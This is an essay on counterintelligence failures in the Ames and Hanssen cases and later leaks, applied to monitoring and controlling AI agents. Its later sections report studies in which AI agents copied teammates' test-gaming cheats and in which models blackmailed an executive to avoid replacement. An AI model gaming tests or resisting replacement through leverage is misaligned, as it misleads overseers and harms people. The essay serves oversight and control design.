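Employers choose when to vet and test their staff. Between these checks, colleagues of Ames and Hanssen kept noticing signs of trouble, and some reported them. Most of these warnings went no further than the person who first heard them, so nobody who could have opened an investigation saw them together.

### What colleagues noticed about Ames

At a Christmas party in 1973, Ames got so drunk that CIA security staff had to help him home. The following Christmas a security officer found him drunk and in a compromising position with a colleague. The Office of Security put a confidential memo about each incident in his security file, but according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, his supervisors apparently never heard about either.

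Supervisors usually knew about later incidents but wrote little down. Ames left a briefcase on the subway with papers that could have exposed a Soviet source, and he seems to have received only a verbal reprimand. In Mexico City he had a loud argument with a Cuban official at an embassy reception, and after a traffic accident he was too drunk to answer the police. A supervisor there asked headquarters to have him assessed for alcohol abuse, and he got one counselling session. The medical office did not ask the Office of Security or his own directorate what they knew about his drinking. His blood tests were normal, and he denied having a problem.

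In April 1983, Ames's supervisors in Mexico advised against giving him a staff job elsewhere in Latin America, citing his drinking, his missing accounts and his poor work. Within six months he was running the Soviet counterintelligence branch. A former colleague from New York, where Ames had done well, had asked for him, and nobody told his new managers about his record in Mexico.

In February 1985, one warning got as far as a recommendation to move Ames to a less sensitive job. The counterintelligence staff made it because he planned to marry Rosario Casas Dupuy, a Colombian who had been a paid CIA source. The head of the operations directorate agreed, but there is no record that anyone then acted on it. Two months later, Ames walked into the Soviet embassy. A transfer would have limited what else he could learn, though he would still have had the secrets he already knew.

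One supervisor recalled that Ames was drunk about three times a week in Rome. After a reception in 1987, he passed out in the street and woke up in hospital. His supervisor told him off, and the agency later extended his posting by a year. A subordinate who suspected that Ames was hiding meetings with a Soviet official searched the office database and concluded that he was, but told no senior manager. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1994) noted that Ames never received an official reprimand in his 31 years at the CIA.

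Heavy drinking by itself would have been a poor guide to espionage. Ames said that others in the directorate had much worse alcohol problems, and he may have been right. But far fewer officers must have combined heavy drinking with security violations, unreported meetings with Soviet officials and sudden wealth, and someone had to know all four facts to notice the combination.

### What colleagues noticed about Hanssen

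In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, FBI agent Mark Wauck, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. He reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in the FBI's Chicago office. The two men remember the conversation very differently, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General believed Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed Wauck's concerns, partly because no rule required him to pass them on, and Hanssen went on spying for another sixteen months.

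Later, while he was at the State Department, Hanssen tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer. The FBI's computer specialists found the software, documented it and referred the matter to the official in charge of security programmes. Hanssen told the official he needed it to connect a colour printer. He faced no consequences, and nobody recorded the incident in his personnel or security file.

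The explanation was not absurd, since a frustrated employee might use such a tool to get around an administrator's password. But Hanssen had broken into colleagues' hard drives a few years earlier and called it a security demonstration, so anyone who knew both stories would have had reason to doubt the second. The FBI did discipline him once, with a censure and a five-day suspension, for a physical altercation with a female colleague.

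### A central file and a duty to tell the FBI

After the Hanssen case, the inspector general recommended a central file of adverse information about FBI employees with access to sensitive material. Staff would have to record any allegation about a colleague's trustworthiness and send it to the file, which the FBI's counterintelligence staff could consult directly. The inspector general also recommended that the FBI record security violations in the employee's security file, investigate them, and keep a database of them to look for patterns. In July 2003 the FBI reported that it had set up a security incident programme under a new compliance unit, and that its security and counterintelligence divisions would meet every month.

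A central file helps only if someone reads the entries together. The security officer who dealt with both warnings about Leandro Aragoncillo took three months to connect them.

A central file of warnings can also do harm. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, was convinced that the KGB had penetrated the agency. His suspicions led the CIA to fire several officers without good reason, and it later compensated some of them. According to the Senate committee, the reaction against Angleton weakened counterintelligence for years and made managers slow to suspect their own staff when the losses of 1985 began. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy* describes how a Soviet source's claim that the FBI had a mole led to a hunt that cast suspicion on hundreds of agents over three decades. Each entry in a central file should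 therefore record what the witness saw, separately from what they concluded, and how the inquiry ended. Otherwise an allegation that investigators disproved can follow someone for the rest of their career.

Warnings also have to pass between organisations. Under a 1988 agreement, the CIA was supposed to give the FBI timely notice of any conduct by its officers that raised counterintelligence concerns. The colleague's tip about Ames's wealth came the following year, and the CIA soon found three cash transactions totalling more than $50,000. It did not tell the FBI about any of this until mid-1991, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997).

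Congress replaced this agreement with a legal duty in October 1994, in section 811 of that year's intelligence act. The U.S. Code (2013) requires the head of every executive department or agency to make sure that the FBI is "advised immediately" of any information suggesting that classified material may have reached a foreign power without authorisation. Because the duty applies when material "may have" been disclosed, an agency no longer has to decide first whether it has a case or a suspect. In 1990, CIA officials had believed that they had too little information on Ames for the FBI to open an investigation.

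Even with the joint team formed in 1991, information did not always reach the people who needed it. In August 1992, the team matched Ames's deposits to his meetings. Although two of the team's members came from the FBI, FBI headquarters did not receive the finding until January 1993.

The duty also does little when the spy works at the FBI, because every agency's suspicions go there. To address this, the inspector general proposed in 2003 that senior officials from the CIA and other agencies rotate through a post in the FBI's counterespionage section. An AI company that investigates its own models is in a similar position to the FBI. If its agents cause an incident, someone outside the company should hear about it before the company has decided what it means.

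### Who could have known

An access list names everyone who could have known a betrayed secret. Investigators can draw one up without suspecting anyone in particular. The Senate committee wanted the CIA to draw up such a list as soon as it learned it had lost a source.

The FBI task force that looked into the loss of Motorin and Martynov could not draw up such a list. It estimated that as many as 250 employees in the Washington Field Office alone had probably known about the two men, and then gave up investigating them. It did not check whether any of them had unreported Soviet contacts, a drink or drug problem, or sudden wealth. Its final report did not mention that the task force had investigated almost none of the people who could have been the spy.

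Comparing the lists of people who knew each betrayed secret narrows the suspects much further than a single list does. Suppose a spy has 1,000 innocent colleagues and betrays four secrets, each known to 200 of those colleagues. If knowledge of the secrets is spread at random, each list removes about four-fifths of the remaining innocent colleagues, leaving one or two after all four. With *n* innocent colleagues, a share *q* of whom know each secret, about *nq*^*k* remain after *k* lists.

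Comparing the lists helps less in a real office, because people who work together tend to know the same secrets. Suppose instead that 30 of the 1,000 work in the spy's section and know all four secrets, while the rest know them at random. The lists are as long as before, but many more people appear on all four.

| Lists compared | Innocent colleagues left, knowledge spread at random | Innocent colleagues left, 30 know everything |
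|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 35 |
| 4 | about 2 | 31 |

When many suspects have the same access, more lists of who had access would hardly help, and investigators need a different sort of evidence. The joint CIA and FBI team faced this problem. Of the 198 CIA employees who had known about lost cases, about 40, including Ames, had access to nearly all of them. His bank deposits then set him apart. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that investigators could have drawn up the list and obtained the deposit records in 1987 or 1988.

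The method also becomes unreliable if the records are incomplete. If each list misses 5% of the people who knew a secret, a spy has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of appearing on all four. Counting how many lists each person is on is safer than dropping anyone who is missing from one.

Searching for one person who knew about every lost source also fails when there is more than one spy. By July 1988 the CIA had concluded that it had lost 16 recruited sources. Edward Lee Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have betrayed the other six. A search for one person who had known about all 16 would have cleared Howard, who was guilty. The six cases that no known spy could explain were the best place to start looking for another spy.

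The team's final report, in March 1993, listed the 40 CIA employees but did not single out Ames, even though the team already had strong evidence against him. It contained no comparable list of FBI employees. It raised the possibility of a spy in the FBI but recommended no meaningful action to look for one.

The FBI's own studies had done no better. One, begun in 1987, reviewed old allegations about spies in the bureau in chronological order. It had reached only the 1960s by late 1988, and the FBI abandoned it the next summer. Another examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986 and suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely cause, though Hanssen had betrayed most of the important operations.

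### The wrong suspect

After Ames's arrest, the FBI knew there was at least one more spy and decided early on that he worked for the CIA. It came to suspect Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer who had worked on the case of Felix Bloch, the diplomat who had been warned. According to The Washington Times (2011), the FBI's theory was that only Kelley could have tipped off the KGB. The FBI had overlooked its own staff, including Hanssen, who had done it.

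Bend Bulletin's obituary *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011) reports that investigators followed and interrogated Kelley, that he was suspended, and that they told him he might face a capital charge. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* reports that the investigation lasted four years and nearly destroyed his life and career. The FBI eventually exonerated him.

The inspector general thought that the FBI's initial choice of suspect was understandable, but that holding on to it was a mistake. An extensive investigation produced no conclusive evidence, but the squad read the suspect's ambiguous behaviour as support for its theory and believed that an objective, scientific process had picked him out. Several senior managers had serious doubts but did not press them. In its 70-page report to the Justice Department, the FBI nevertheless expressed no doubts and left out weaknesses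 in the evidence. Throughout the search, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one.

The longer investigators watch an innocent officer, the more likely they are to suspect him wrongly. Suppose he has a 5% chance each month of doing something that looks suspicious. Over four years, the chance of at least one incident is about 91% (1 − 0.95⁴⁸). To judge what an incident means, investigators need to know how often other people do the same thing, which they can't learn by watching one man. The owner of an AI agent can make this comparison easily by running a different model through the same tasks and counting how often it does the same thing.

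### What to do with a suspect

The FBI had to watch Hanssen without alarming him, so it created a headquarters job that suited his skills and looked like a late reward for a stalled career. The job also ended the unsupervised days at the State Department that had given him so much time to spy. On 12 February 2001 the FBI found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a drop site, and it arrested him six days later.

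The CIA handled Ames much less carefully. In 1990 it put him on a promotion panel, although he ranked third from the bottom among 200 officers in his group. The panel gave him the personnel records of a whole grade of operations officers. In September 1991 the CIA let him return to study the KGB in the Soviet division, which had forced him out the year before. His transfer to the Counternarcotics Center that December seems to have been the first to take the suspicions about him into account, but the centre's managers did not learn of them until 1993, so they had no reason before then to check what he could access.

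Meanwhile, the officer whose unusual spending turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance lost access to sensitive operations. He had also had trouble with polygraph tests and made damaging admissions during them, so money was not the only concern. Even so, the CIA restricted an officer who had nothing to do with the losses and left the one who had caused them in place.

The Senate committee recommended telling a suspect's current and future supervisors about the suspicion. It also wanted the CIA to review everything a suspect could reach and to reduce that access without alerting them. These aims conflict because any supervisor who knows might let it slip, and a sudden loss of access could also alert the suspect. The conflict is milder for an AI agent, because its owner can remove a permission in seconds without a cover story such as a promotion, and the agent can't flee to a foreign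 embassy. It is harder to decide how many agents to restrict.

### Pooling incidents

A company that uses an AI model may run too few sessions to recognise a pattern of misbehaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 20,000, and 50 companies each run 2,000 sessions a week. A single company has less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident in a given week, and would probably treat one as a fluke. Together, the companies run 100,000 sessions a week and should see about five incidents.

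Each company should report incidents to a shared file, as the FBI's employees were meant to report on colleagues. A useful entry gives the exact model version, the task, the agent's permissions, what the agent did and what the owner found out afterwards. The file should include incidents with an innocent explanation, because a series of similar incidents can be suspicious even if each one has been explained. It should also record the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, since otherwise a popular model will look worse than a rarely used one.

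Companies have reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and the confidentiality of their customers' work. The CIA had its own reasons, and a voluntary agreement did not overcome them. A reporting duty with a low threshold, like the one in section 811, would probably work better, but it would also produce many trivial reports that someone would have to be paid to read.

### Suspending one copy or all of them

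Misconduct by one copy of a model counts against all the others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats a model's harmful goals as something that emerged in its training, and every copy has had the same training. (The survey adds that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because it defines one as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation.)

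Here is a rough calculation. Suppose that an owner thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is untrustworthy. An untrustworthy model would cause a certain kind of serious incident in a given month with probability 20%, and a trustworthy one would cause it by accident with probability 0.1%. After one such incident, the chance that the model is untrustworthy is

(0.01 × 0.20) ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 67%.

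That 67% applies to every copy, including those that have done nothing wrong. The figure depends heavily on the accident rate, and would fall to about 9% if trustworthy models caused such incidents 2% of the time. Pooled records are the best way to estimate the accident rate.

But training is only one possible cause. The agent may have had bad instructions or read something that misled it. The owner can often find the cause by restoring the agent to its state just before the incident and rerunning it many times with one thing changed.

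| The misconduct mostly stops when the owner | Likely source | What to suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Removes one document or message | Shared material | Every agent that read it, whatever its model |
| Corrects the instructions or a faulty tool | The way the role is set up | Every agent in that role |
| Clears the agent's stored notes | What this instance has kept | That instance, and any that received its notes |
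| Substitutes a different model | The model itself | Every copy of it |

More than one row may apply, because a bad document may affect only one model. The replays take time, so a sensible rule is to stop the instance that misbehaved and remove the most dangerous permissions from all other copies of the model until the results are in. If 30 of 1,000 copies can delete records or send files outside the organisation, the other 970 can usually carry on while someone investigates. It's safer to remove permissions before the investigation is finished because they are easy to restore, while a file that has left the organisation may be impossible to retrieve.

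### How cheating spread between agents

Until recently there was little evidence on how much agents pick up from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not cheat on the tests, and any agent that could not complete the task had to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could break the rule against cheating, for example, by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

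Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its main results come from several set-ups, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
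| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record also cheated. Catching the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading while other agents could still read them.

In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

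Two explanations for the copying are plausible, and both probably apply. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which fits the large effect of changing only the label. The record also gives them a method that works when every honest solution fails, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat. An owner can withdraw the permission by correcting the label, but must remove the example itself to withdraw the method. Vaid did not test whether removing the example would stop the spread.

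Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Within three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether agents cheat depends heavily on the task.

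Warnings worked best early. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the warning came after the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated. A note that an honest agent left in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Anyone deciding what to suspend can therefore remove most of the carry-over by replacing the instance that saw the cheat, provided that its replacement does not see the cheat too. This is another reason to keep the pooled incident file away from working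 agents, since it would show them ways to cheat.

Results also varied by model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model tested, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

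### Giving an agent someone to tell

Wauck had a concern, but nobody was obliged to deal with it. An AI agent in conflict with its instructions can be in a similar position, and may do something drastic because it sees no acceptable way out. An escalation channel lets it refer the conflict to an independent reviewer instead.

Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested this across ten models and 66,600 samples, using the scenario in which a model could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. The controls came from two bodies of research on people. The critical-pathway model describes how an employee under stress can move from a grievance to a harmful act, and where an employer might step in. Situational crime prevention aims to change the setting in which people offend rather than the people themselves.

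The main control was an escalation channel run from outside the agent's chain of command. Using it guaranteed a pause and an independent review. A second control added an email bulletin about compliance with company rules.

| Controls in place | Average blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.73% |
| Escalation channel | 1.21% |
| Escalation channel and compliance bulletin | 0.85% |

Without the controls, about 387 out of 1,000 agents in this position would resort to blackmail. The channel alone would reduce that to about 12, and adding the bulletin would reduce it to 8 or 9. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, also used the executive's affair as leverage in versions where their goals did not conflict with the company's and nobody was about to replace them. The channel stopped that too, though it is unclear why the models had done it.

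This is a very large effect for a control that is easy to implement, but it comes from a single scenario. The original scenario was designed to leave the models without a good option, so adding one was likely to help. The pause also partly served the agent's goal by delaying its replacement. A model that takes a delay would not necessarily accept the reviewer's decision. A disloyal agent could also use the channel to stall or to discredit someone who stood in its way.

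Vaid's experiments are a useful check because every agent in them could also avoid cheating by writing "ABORT" and reporting the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 did so every time it saw an accepted cheat, while most GPT-5.6 Luna agents in that position cheated. Unlike the other channel, "ABORT" came with no promise that anyone would respond, and using it meant giving up on the task. A channel may work well only when the agent has reason to expect an answer, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds directly.

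An owner who sets up a channel for agents to report concerns has to staff it. The reviewer should not be the person whose instruction caused the conflict, and should have to record each report and reply by a deadline. The pause during review should freeze only the disputed action, so that an agent gains little by raising false alarms. Agents' reports also belong in the incident file, because if ten copies of a model object to the same instruction, the instruction may be faulty.

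## Keeping the controls working over the years

By the end of 1994, the Ames inquiries had published much of what the FBI needed to catch Hanssen, but the FBI acted on little of it. Hanssen was not spying at the time and had more than six years left until retirement. After his arrest, the FBI removed some of its existing protections and left others unrepaired for years.

### What the FBI did not learn from Ames

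After Ames, the CIA built the Human Intelligence Control System, which limits who receives information about its most sensitive human sources and sets rules for how staff handle it. The Webster Commission suggested in 2002 that the FBI consider adopting the system, and the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended in 2003 that it do so. Four years later, the Inspector General reported that the FBI was still not considering it. The FBI said it ran more human sources than any other intelligence agency and preferred its own "business model", which the inspectors could not yet assess.

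The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs found that the FBI's Security Countermeasures Branch lost 18% of its staff between 1994, the year of Ames's arrest, and the start of fiscal year 2000. In August 2001, six months after Hanssen's arrest, only 174 employees worked on security programmes, or 0.64% of the FBI's staff. Their budget belonged to the National Security Division, where Hanssen had spent most of his career, and the division's managers often cut it or used security staff for operations.

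In the FBI's field offices, security was often a side duty for agents who wanted to get back to investigations. Colleagues sometimes saw security officers as "poor performers" or as "retired in place". Inspectors usually spent a day or less on an office's security, and many knew little about the subject. The FBI did not judge office heads on security. Some security officers told the commission that their office heads had asked them to accept criticism of security in place of negative findings on the programmes that did count towards the heads' evaluations.

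Other agencies were no quicker to learn. In 1986 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence urged them to study one another's failures, but in 1994 a joint commission found that they still had no way to do so. The Webster Commission made the same complaint in 2002, after finding that agencies usually reformed only when they discovered a spy of their own. It wanted the FBI to send Congress a plan within six months and then a progress report every year for three years. The CIA had filed such reports after Ames, apparently with good results.

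### The October 2001 decision

On 3 October 2001, less than eight months after Hanssen's arrest, FBI headquarters ordered staff to enter every case in ACS. Staff now needed an assistant director's approval to restrict a case or keep it out of the system. In a second message on 10 October, headquarters announced that many existing restrictions would end that evening.

Sixteen types of case, including international terrorism and hostage-taking, were no longer automatically restricted to the office that had opened them. Three more were no longer automatically restricted to named people. Agents had less than a day to learn of the change, review their cases and ask an assistant director for an exemption.

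The FBI made the change because restricted files had been slowing down the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The deputy director and five other senior officials approved the first message, but the FBI's security staff had almost no part in the decision. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs thought the change might be defensible but objected to how the FBI had made it, because the process gave everyone the impression that security staff did not matter in a crisis.

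The change let staff throughout the FBI read material from secret surveillance warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a result the commission thought nobody had foreseen. The law and Justice Department rules tightly limited the use of this material in criminal cases. On 12 October the FBI's general counsel ordered staff to put a warning on newly uploaded FISA material, but the order did not cover material already in the system. The FBI could not easily undo the change, because ACS had no separate category for cases with FISA material, so nobody could list them, and agents might already have used what they had read.

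The FBI could have made a narrower exception by opening the restricted files only to the people investigating the attacks. The investigation was enormous, so this would still have exposed a lot, but the FBI would have known who had access and could have withdrawn it afterwards.

### The case for wider sharing

The officials who lifted the restrictions had just seen what can happen when information does not reach the people who need it. The Washington Times (2004) quoted an August 2001 email by an FBI agent who had been unable to pursue two of the future hijackers, though they were known to be in the country. "Someday someone will die," the agent wrote, and the public would not understand why the FBI had not done more. The email was about the "wall", the legal separation between intelligence and criminal investigations, rather than the restrictions on ACS, but the two had similar effects.

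Secrecy was only part of the problem, since lifting restrictions does little for an agent who cannot search the files. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* describes how the FBI failed to pass on or fully evaluate what it had received about these two men and about Osama bin Laden's efforts to send students to American flight schools. According to The Village Voice, the staff of the commission investigating the attacks found that the FBI's information systems were so poor that agents usually did not know what colleagues in their own office were working on.

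A more general objection to need to know is that it assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, as the Center for American Progress' *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy* explains. In an investigation, this is often impossible. An agent who holds half of a clue may not know the other half exists, and so can't ask for it.

The 9/11 Commission recommended a network through which agencies could share information. It also proposed that agencies separate a report's content from the details of its source as soon as they write it, so that more people could read the content. Separating the two would also have helped against Hanssen, since he did the most harm by revealing who the sources were, which most readers of a report don't need to know.

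Wider sharing also made it easier to prosecute spies. Before 2002, the FBI believed the law barred it from consulting the Justice Department's espionage prosecutors until a case was almost certain to go to court. The head of the prosecutors' section told the inspectors that his lawyers regularly advised agents once this barrier was removed. Earlier advice might have exposed the weaknesses in the case against Brian Kelley, the innocent CIA officer.

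Access limits that are too tight and limits that are too loose both do harm, but managers notice the first kind of mistake sooner. An investigator who can't open a file complains the same day, while a spy who opens too many may go unnoticed for years. Unless someone has the job of arguing for the limits, everyday pressure will tend to loosen them.

### The replacement that never arrived

In November 2000 Congress gave the FBI $379 million for Trilogy, a programme to renew its networks, desktop computers and some of its applications, including ACS. The FBI first expected the work to take about three years, then planned to finish in two, and in October 2001 its director ordered an even faster schedule. This left no time to improve security, which a separate programme was supposed to do later. That programme was expected to receive only about $64 million of the $114 million requested for it.

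The FBI's new Security Division commissioned an assessment from the research organisation RAND. In the resulting report, *Reinforcing Security at the FBI*, Treverton, Darilek and colleagues (2003) warned that the longer the FBI put off its security decisions, the more likely Trilogy was to lack the necessary protections. They also saw improvement, as field offices that had neglected repeat background checks a year earlier were now phoning ahead for the next month's list.

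In July 2003, the FBI refused to repair ACS. That would have been reasonable if the replacement, Virtual Case File, had arrived that December, because a repair might have been useful for only a few months. In an audit, the inspector general blamed the replacement's failure in January 2005 on poorly defined requirements, weak control of technology spending, and poor oversight and continuity among the project's managers.

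The next replacement was Sentinel, a $425 million project due for completion in December 2009. Its first phase, in June 2007, gave staff easier access to the information in ACS through a web page, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The FBI did not put the full system into use until July 2012, so a repair in 2003 could have been useful for about nine years.

The FBI also gave up some of its protection before it had anything better. Until about 2003, a unit of 20 people trained staff to use ACS and other systems. The FBI could have kept teaching agents to restrict their files without any new software, but it stopped the field training because Virtual Case File was coming, then dissolved the unit in a reorganisation. By 2007 there was one ACS instructor, who had not managed to train any field office in two years despite regular requests.

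A company that runs AI agents nearly always has a new model or platform on the way, so it can always put off repairing a control on the grounds that a replacement is coming. It should ask whether the repair would still be worthwhile if the replacement came a year late. It should also keep the old control running until the new one has been working for a while.

### Scoring the 21 recommendations

The inspector general's 2007 review assessed each of its 21 recommendations but gave no overall score. The table counts a recommendation as done if the inspectors judged that the FBI had addressed it, and as partly done if they saw progress but also unfinished work or an unfulfilled promise. A more generous reader might count two or three of the partly done recommendations as done.

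| Subject | Done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for spies inside the FBI | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Working with the Justice Department | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recruiting and protecting sources | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal security | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Managing investigations and staff | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 21** | **7** | **12** | **2** |

The seven finished reforms were mostly rules, such as the recusal policy, or better working relationships, such as the one with prosecutors. Laws passed after September 11 had already pushed the FBI towards some of these. The ten internal-security reforms needed software, trained staff and years of funding, and after four years the FBI had completed none of them.

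The central file of warnings about employees was one of the two not done. Several offices shared such information informally, but this depended heavily on how well their current managers got along. The supporting software was not due until 2012.

The other was a way to track classified documents and stop people from carrying them out. The FBI replied that no workable technology could control every sensitive sheet of paper, and that employees can carry the most sensitive secrets in their heads. It preferred to spend its money on digital controls. The inspectors accepted that the problem was hard, but pointed out that the new plan did not address Hanssen's habit of walking out with papers.

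Some of the "done" scores rely on the FBI's assurances. Hanssen had spent six years at the State Department without supervision or a performance review, and the inspectors accepted the FBI's new procedures for such postings as adequate "if followed". It is much easier to verify that a written procedure exists than to verify that people follow it.

The review prompted some of the progress. The FBI had set up the permanent spy-hunting unit that the inspectors wanted, but had also given it two other programmes to run. For several years the FBI disagreed that the unit should have a single job, then agreed after the inspectors raised the point again. It also asked the CIA for an official to help lead its counterespionage section. An assistant director told the Associated Press that the FBI intended to carry out the remaining measures too, but he gave no timeframe (Yen, 2007).

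### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Three large leaks since then tested the controls in other parts of the government. The leakers passed documents to journalists, activists or online friends rather than to a foreign intelligence service, and many people regard Manning and Snowden as whistleblowers. The controls on copying and access are much the same whatever the motive.

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. She could read the cables because the State Department shared them widely over a classified military network, partly in response to September 11. The network lacked a limit on copying. Defense Department officials told a Senate committee in March 2011 that they had since disabled copying to removable media on all but about 12% of its computers. The CIA's inspector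 general had warned about the same weakness in 1994, after Ames used floppy disks.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), used a system administrator's broad access to copy a huge number of files before he left for Hong Kong in 2013. The NSA lacked close supervision of the people who ran its computers. In 2016, the House intelligence committee concluded that the agency had still not done enough to prevent another such leak, in a hostile report whose account of Snowden he disputes. An audit by the Defense Department's inspector general that year found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with special computer privileges and had not fully installed the technology for monitoring them.

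Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. People ignored the controls that existed. The Air Force inspector general found that members of his unit knew of as many as four times he had looked at intelligence he did not need for his job. A few who knew most of the story held back details because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general thought the leaks would probably have ended months earlier if they had reported everything they knew. The unit also had no controls on what staff printed, so paper was still a gap sixteen years after the FBI decided not to track it.

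### Did the reforms reduce the harm?

Nobody knows whether the reforms worked, and the published conviction counts are too small to show it. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs cites 80 federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999, or about 4.4 a year. If reforms then prevented a quarter of all spying, the next ten years would bring about 33 convictions instead of 44. But the totals for two separate decades would typically differ by about nine through chance alone, so a fall of 11 would be weak evidence that the reforms had worked.

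Convictions also depend on how many spies the government catches:

convictions = number of spies × share caught and convicted.

Counts of known spies are a poor measure of whether controls work, because they leave out the spies nobody caught. If reforms halved the number of spies from 100 to 50 and doubled the share caught from 20% to 40%, there would be 20 convictions both before and after, even though the reforms had been a great success. Reported cases of espionage by Americans doubled between the 1950s and the 1970s and doubled again in the 1980s, but this could reflect more spying, better detection or a greater willingness to prosecute.

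Researchers also have no comparison group, because Congress and the president imposed many of the reforms on all the intelligence agencies at about the same time. This happened just after the Soviet Union collapsed, while offices were moving from paper to computers, so researchers can't separate the effect of the reforms from everything else that changed.

The time between betrayal and discovery was shorter in several later cases, but the controls don't deserve much credit for that. Ames went undetected for almost nine years and Hanssen for more than twenty, while the FBI caught Leandro Aragoncillo, the analyst who spied for Philippine politicians, about ten months after he began misusing ACS. (He had been passing on documents from the White House for years before that.) Manning and Teixeira went undetected for only months. But the government caught Manning after she confided in a hacker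 who reported her, Snowden named himself, and Teixeira's documents spread across the internet. A leak becomes known once it is published, while a spy's client keeps quiet.

The best-supported conclusion is only that the reforms gave the FBI tools it had lacked, and that audits repeatedly found staff were not using them fully. The owner of AI agents can learn more by running the same agents in a simulated workplace with and without a control and comparing the damage.

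### Security staff who can say no

At the FBI, the people responsible for security depended on managers who had other priorities. An AI company has a similar problem if its security team's budget and promotions depend on the head of the product the team is checking, because the team will find it hard to delay a launch.

The Webster Commission wanted the FBI's security chief to report directly to the director, and wanted anyone who certified a computer system to be independent of the people who built or ran it. It also described how the CIA placed security officers in operational units for two years at a time. The unit's managers supervised them day to day, but the officers reported to the Office of Security. A company could place security staff in its product teams under the same arrangement. A business too small for a separate security department could give the job to someone outside the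 team that runs the agents, and let that person stop an agent without asking the team first.

Security staff also need to know what they are protecting. As of September 2000, the FBI had formally approved the security of eight computer systems, and its security staff didn't know it ran any others. An FBI official then told a Senate committee that there were at least fifty, about thirty of which handled classified information. Agents are much easier to create than computer systems, so the owner should regularly check the security team's list against the ledger of running copies.

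### Exceptions that expire

Every organisation sometimes has to relax a control in a hurry. For AI agents, a written exception should name the control, the agents exempted, the reason, the person who approved it and the date it ends. Security staff should give an opinion before anyone approves the exception, even if they have only an hour, and someone more senior can overrule them in writing.

The end date matters because exceptions accumulate. If a company grants three a month and never withdraws any, it will have 180 after five years, and nobody will remember the reasons for most of them. If each expires after three months unless someone renews it, there will be about nine at any time, which one person can review in an afternoon. Renewals need a fresh reason, or people will approve them automatically.

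Ending an exception does not take back what an agent has already read under it. Someone at the commission's hearings or interviews compared restoring the restrictions in ACS to putting toothpaste back in the tube. An agent could read in an evening what took FBI staff months. The owner should open as few files as possible to the agent, log everything it reads under the exception, and clear its notes afterwards.

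### Testing the controls and the people

The FBI plan that Treverton and colleagues reviewed in 2003 lacked a serious "red team", a group that tries to break through its own organisation's security. The FBI planned to measure whether it had hired staff and set up programmes, but it had barely considered how to measure whether these worked.

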